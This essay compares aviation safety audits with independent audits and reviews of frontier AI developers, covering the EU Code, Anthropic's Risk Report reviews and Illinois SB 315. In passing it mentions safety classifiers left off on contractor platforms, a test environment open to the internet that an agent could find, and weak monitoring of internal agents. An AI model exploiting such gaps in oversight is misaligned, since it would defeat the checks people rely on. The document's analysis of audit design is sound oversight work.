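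The safety case for the British military's Nimrod aircraft became a formality. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had been written only a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. They had missed the dangers that led to the fire and left many of the hazards they did identify unresolved.

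An AI developer doesn't have 30 years of safe operation to rely on, but its staff could make the same mistake by assuming that a training run is safe because the last one caused no trouble. A safety case would be harder to treat as a formality if it specified, before the run began, which test results would stop the run.

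## Who carries out the reviews and who sees the findings

BAE Systems wrote the Nimrod's safety case, and another company, QinetiQ, was supposed to give the defence ministry an independent view of it. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ tacitly approved the case without having read BAE's reports. QinetiQ didn't work for BAE and had no obvious reason to favour BAE, but its independence was no safeguard because it didn't do the checking.

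### Independence within an airline

ICAO's manual advises that internal audits work best when the auditors are independent of the function they audit. European guidance calls for the same independence and gives the compliance monitoring manager direct access to the accountable manager. At the airline with the painted stop lines, the head of ground handling could dispute an audit of the parking area but could not soften it before the chief executive read it. The American rule requires audits but does not specify who must conduct them. This flexibility helps a small charter company, where the only person who understands the maintenance records may be the one who keeps them. Such a company can hire an outside auditor.

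Internal auditors still depend on their employer. An auditor who embarrasses the chief pilot may want to return to flying under that same person next year. The expert panel on Boeing found a similar problem among Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to reduce interference, but the panel concluded that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who loses work first.

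Direct access to the chief executive also helps less if the chief executive caused the problem, for example by cutting the budget for repainting.

Auditors may share the assumptions of the people they audit. An auditor who flew for the airline for 20 years may have landed from many unstable approaches, and may agree with the other pilots that the criteria for a stable approach are unrealistic. That auditor could be honest and still not think the landings worth reporting.

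### The IOSA programme

In 2003 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade association, launched an outside audit called the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Airlines that sold seats on each other's flights had been auditing one another separately, and a shared audit saved much of that work. Auditors from accredited organisations normally visit an airline every two years. An airline that passes appears on a public registry, and IATA requires its members to pass. The audit report is not public, but other airlines can obtain it with the audited airline's permission.

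IOSA auditors have traditionally checked whether the airline has documented and implemented each standard. These checks roughly match the grades "present" and "operating" on the regulators' scale, so the audit mostly tests conformity. IATA has since introduced a risk-based version, which adjusts the scope to the airline and also assesses how mature its main safety programmes are. This comes closer to testing effectiveness, although an airline could have a mature programme for analysing flight data and still have pilots who ignore its go-around policy.

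IATA reports lower accident rates among registered airlines than among others, but safer airlines may simply be likelier to pass.

IOSA also depends on the airlines it audits. Airlines own the trade association and pay for the audits, and many auditors used to work for airlines. But aviation also relies on government inspectors, who can suspend an airline's licence, and on accident investigators such as the NTSB, who publish what earlier audits missed.

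### Assurance to the board under Measure 8.1

Measure 8.1 of the EU Code requires developers to assign responsibility for "systemic risk assurance". Whoever is responsible must give the board, or another independent body, internal assurance that the company's risk processes and measures are adequate, and external assurance "as appropriate". A large developer is presumed to have met this requirement if it assigns the role to someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent" and, as appropriate, by external assurance.

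These phrases give the developer considerable discretion. The Code lists internal and third-party auditors among the levels of an organisation that may hold responsibilities, but only "if available". A company with neither could argue that a board sub-committee provides equivalent assurance. The Code's requirements are stricter for the executive who monitors systemic risk. To benefit from the presumption, a large developer must ensure that this person does not also run research or product development.

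Measure 8.1 mentions only adequacy, so, like the framework assessment, it leaves unclear whether anyone must check whether the safeguards work. It also suggests a likely reader for the framework assessment only at smaller companies, where the board may fulfil its role by approving the assessment. The AI Office receives any available reports from outside model evaluators and security reviewers with the Model Report, but the measure does not require developers to send it their internal auditors' findings.

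Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that developers bought outside evaluations of particular models and certificates for information security. They found little evidence that anyone provided assurance about company-wide governance or compliance with the frameworks.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

The best-known argument for filling that gap is *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023). The paper uses "internal audit" in the corporate sense of a permanent team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable that account is.

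This differs from aviation, where the auditor usually reports to the accountable executive. The difference matters at a company like Anthropic, where the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. An auditor who reported to the CEO would have to take any criticism of that decision to one of the people who made it.

Schuett's auditors would verify compliance with the framework, partly by talking to staff, because employees who know that a breach would trigger an expensive pause have a reason to conclude that none has occurred. They would also ask how the company chooses which dangerous capabilities to test for, and whether it has left any out. They might try to predict later test results from early ones, to learn how well the tests generalise. They would attend meetings about the results and challenge convenient interpretations, since the people who build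 a model often evaluate it too. They could hire a red team to attack the company's security. Employees could take concerns to the auditors instead of to their own managers.

Schuett concedes that internal audit would slow developers down. If auditors found a flaw in a risk assessment, repeating the work might delay a release by weeks or months. He thinks the delay would benefit society and perhaps the developer, since rushed releases can be costly. He also accepts that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, so the audit department that Anthropic's stock market listing may bring might have no one who can judge a biology classifier.

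That shortage matters less for some audits than for others. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it, and of the company's governance. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it requires scarce specialists, can hold up releases and goes out of date fastest. System audits cover matters such as access controls, logging and incident response, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the necessary skills.

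The failures of 2026 strengthen the case for system audits. Classifiers were off on contractors' platforms, and a test environment was open to the internet. Both faults were in the systems around a model, and an auditor would not have needed a doctorate in machine learning to find them.

### Third-party compliance reviews

A company can also ask outsiders to check whether it follows its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might be done. It covers conformity and leaves adequacy to a separate kind of review. The table shows the least and most ambitious of the three packages it suggests.

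| Question | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with specialists in each subject |
| What do they see? | Charts, board minutes and public documents | These, plus internal procedures, staff at work and technical systems |
| What do they check against? | The framework's own wording | A detailed list of controls drawn from it |
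| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | A public summary, with detailed results for governments and other key parties |
| What happens after a failure? | No delay to any work | Some work waits until key areas comply |
| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months |

The second row probably makes the most difference. Suppose a reviewer had checked Anthropic's biology classifiers while they were switched off for contractors. A reviewer who saw only policies and board minutes would have read that the company used classifiers and found nothing wrong. Procedural documents might have listed the products the classifiers covered, and a careful reader might have noticed that the contractors' platforms were missing. A reviewer who could interview staff might have learned of the special setting from whoever managed the vendors. With technical access, the reviewer could have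 sent each platform a request that the classifier should block and seen the failure within minutes. All four would be compliance reviews, but only the last would directly test a safeguard.

Homewood and colleagues concede that reviews have several drawbacks. They take managers' time, and some of the expense is fixed, which small developers may find hard to afford. Reviewers who want to keep a large client may be too generous, and a wrongly clean report creates a false sense of security. Wrongly reporting a breach brings undeserved bad publicity. Employees may withhold information because they fear their managers, think nothing will change, or worry that a record of a known hazard could be used against the company in court. Staff who know the date of an annual review may also behave better around that time, like the drivers who stop at the line while an auditor watches.

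They also propose remedies, such as offering confidential interviews, protecting whistleblowers, and not hiring a reviewer that sells the company other services. The company can also review itself first, which saves the external reviewers time. These measures should help, but most of them depend on the company under review. A developer that wanted an easy result could choose the minimalist package, keep the findings private, and truthfully announce that it had passed an independent review.

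### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has committed to two kinds of outside review. One, promised since October 2024, is a roughly annual check of its procedural commitments. Anthropic's public log of policy updates, which runs to 26 May 2026, lists no completed check, though the company has not promised to publish one.

The other review covers the substance of its Risk Reports. Anthropic describes this review as an experiment and promises to "work toward" making it regular practice. It is required when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that a report meets the second condition even if the CEO disagrees. Since Anthropic stated in November that it had reached the threshold, the requirement may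 well apply to its next report.

Under version 3.2, the Trust can request a review of all or part of a report and approve the reviewers, even when a review is not compulsory. It also receives regular briefings on new models, test results and safeguards. These powers are useful because the Trust does not have to wait for executives to decide to seek an outside review. But Anthropic still proposes the reviewers, and a review requested by the Trust may remain private.

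Reviewers should see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, what else would reduce the risk, and whether the public redactions are fair. They may criticise the report or the company's conduct during the review, as long as they don't publish confidential information. This process is more open than IOSA, whose reports the public never sees.

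The reviewers examine Anthropic's evidence that its safeguards work by reading a report and getting some answers to questions, but the policy gives them no right to test the safeguards by attacking them. They also start late, after the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, then asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

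METR has reviewed the section on automated research twice, and MCNAIR has reviewed Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons. Neither simply endorsed the company's account, which is good evidence that they felt free to disagree. But they covered only parts of Anthropic's case, and the policy does not oblige the company to follow their advice. An airline, by contrast, must correct a serious finding from its regulator or risk its licence.

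### Illinois, California and the voluntary pledges

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, making it the first American state law to require annual outside audits of AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a wider move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

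Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that the annual audit duty applies from 1 January 2028 to developers of frontier models that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The firm finds no equivalent duty in California or New York, but WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York required a single audit when a developer first became large enough for its law to apply. On either account, Illinois is the first state to require the audit every year.

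The auditor checks whether a developer complies with its own framework. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full report, while the public gets a redacted summary. Officials who can impose a penalty will therefore read the findings, which the EU Code does not guarantee for a framework assessment.

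This is still mainly an audit of whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. The Act limits this by requiring frameworks to cover certain subjects. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists safeguards, cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. The last item could matter a great deal, since several of the failures of 2026 involved models that no customer was using. An auditor could ask whether the developer ran the tests it promised for internal use. If the developer promised only to "monitor" internal agents, the auditor might have to accept monitoring that discards most genuine alarms.

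California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and developers. Certification was voluntary, but a certified developer would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries. The private bodies would have judged whether the developer had reduced its risks enough, which goes well beyond checking conformity. The weakness is that these bodies might have competed for clients by making certification easier to get, and an injured person would have borne part of the cost of any mistaken certification.

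AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, standards for their conduct and a way to report misconduct. It did not require any developer to hire an auditor. A register would make it easier to notice an auditor with a poor record, but it would not specify what the auditor should examine.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Auditors normally test whether internal controls exist and operate as described, so the accord could produce useful evidence about conformity. How each company defines its controls will determine whether anyone tests how well its safeguards resist attack.

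Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a training run as it happens and might notice an open test environment before an agent does, whereas annual auditors arrive months later. However, evaluators who work alongside staff for a year may adopt their assumptions, and people outside the company will give the findings little weight if the company can decide what the evaluators publish.

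The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Arrangement | What the outsider checks | Access | Who reads the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOSA | Conformity, and now the maturity of safety programmes | Site visit, records and staff | The airline; other airlines with its permission |
| Anthropic's procedural review | Conformity | Not specified in the policy | Anthropic, with no duty to publish |
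| Review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Adequacy, and the evidence for effectiveness | Nearly unredacted report and follow-up questions | Usually the public |
| Illinois audit | Conformity to the developer's framework | Under rules set by the Act | State officials in full; the public in summary |

### Expertise and secrets

The main objection to these duties is that outsiders cannot do the audits. TechNet, a technology industry group, told Illinois lawmakers that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do them, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Lawmakers later clarified who could act as an auditor,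 what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information.

Didech's reply is only partly convincing. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms highly on compliance work but find that they have little knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR have that knowledge but had never conducted a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combining the two, even though shared responsibility can make it harder to say who missed something.

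TechNet is right that AI auditors lack the agreed standards available to an IOSA auditor. But an Illinois auditor compares a company with its own published promises. Much of the subjectivity therefore comes from how the company worded them. A developer worried about subjective audits could make the change Homewood and colleagues suggest, replacing a statement that it "may" consult outside experts with the conditions under which it will.

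Reviews can expose a developer's secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. A list of a developer's weakest safeguards would be valuable to a thief even without model weights.

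However, most reviews can be done without the most dangerous material. A reviewer does not need the model weights to check whether a classifier runs on every platform. Companies can have reviewers read documents in a secure room, and can record which files they open and end their access when the work is done. Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal head of audit could see the most sensitive information and share less of it with outside specialists.

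The added risk also depends on how many people already know the secrets. Anthropic gives its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so five outside reviewers would enlarge that group by at most 2.5%. The risk could rise by more than that, because the reviewers' computers might be easier to attack. Even so, secrecy seems a poor reason to refuse this kind of review, though it is a better reason to limit access to the weights or detailed training methods.

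Expertise and independence are harder to combine than expertise and secrecy. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. But people learn to evaluate frontier models largely by working with the few companies that make them, so even an unpaid reviewer may need access to the next model to stay useful.

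Public testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute depend less on developers for money, and they have found jailbreaks that the companies missed. But they also rely on developers for early access unless a law guarantees it. For private reviewers, a regulator could collect fees from all developers and assign an auditor to each, so that no company chose or directly paid its own auditor. The regulator would need enough expertise to choose auditors well.
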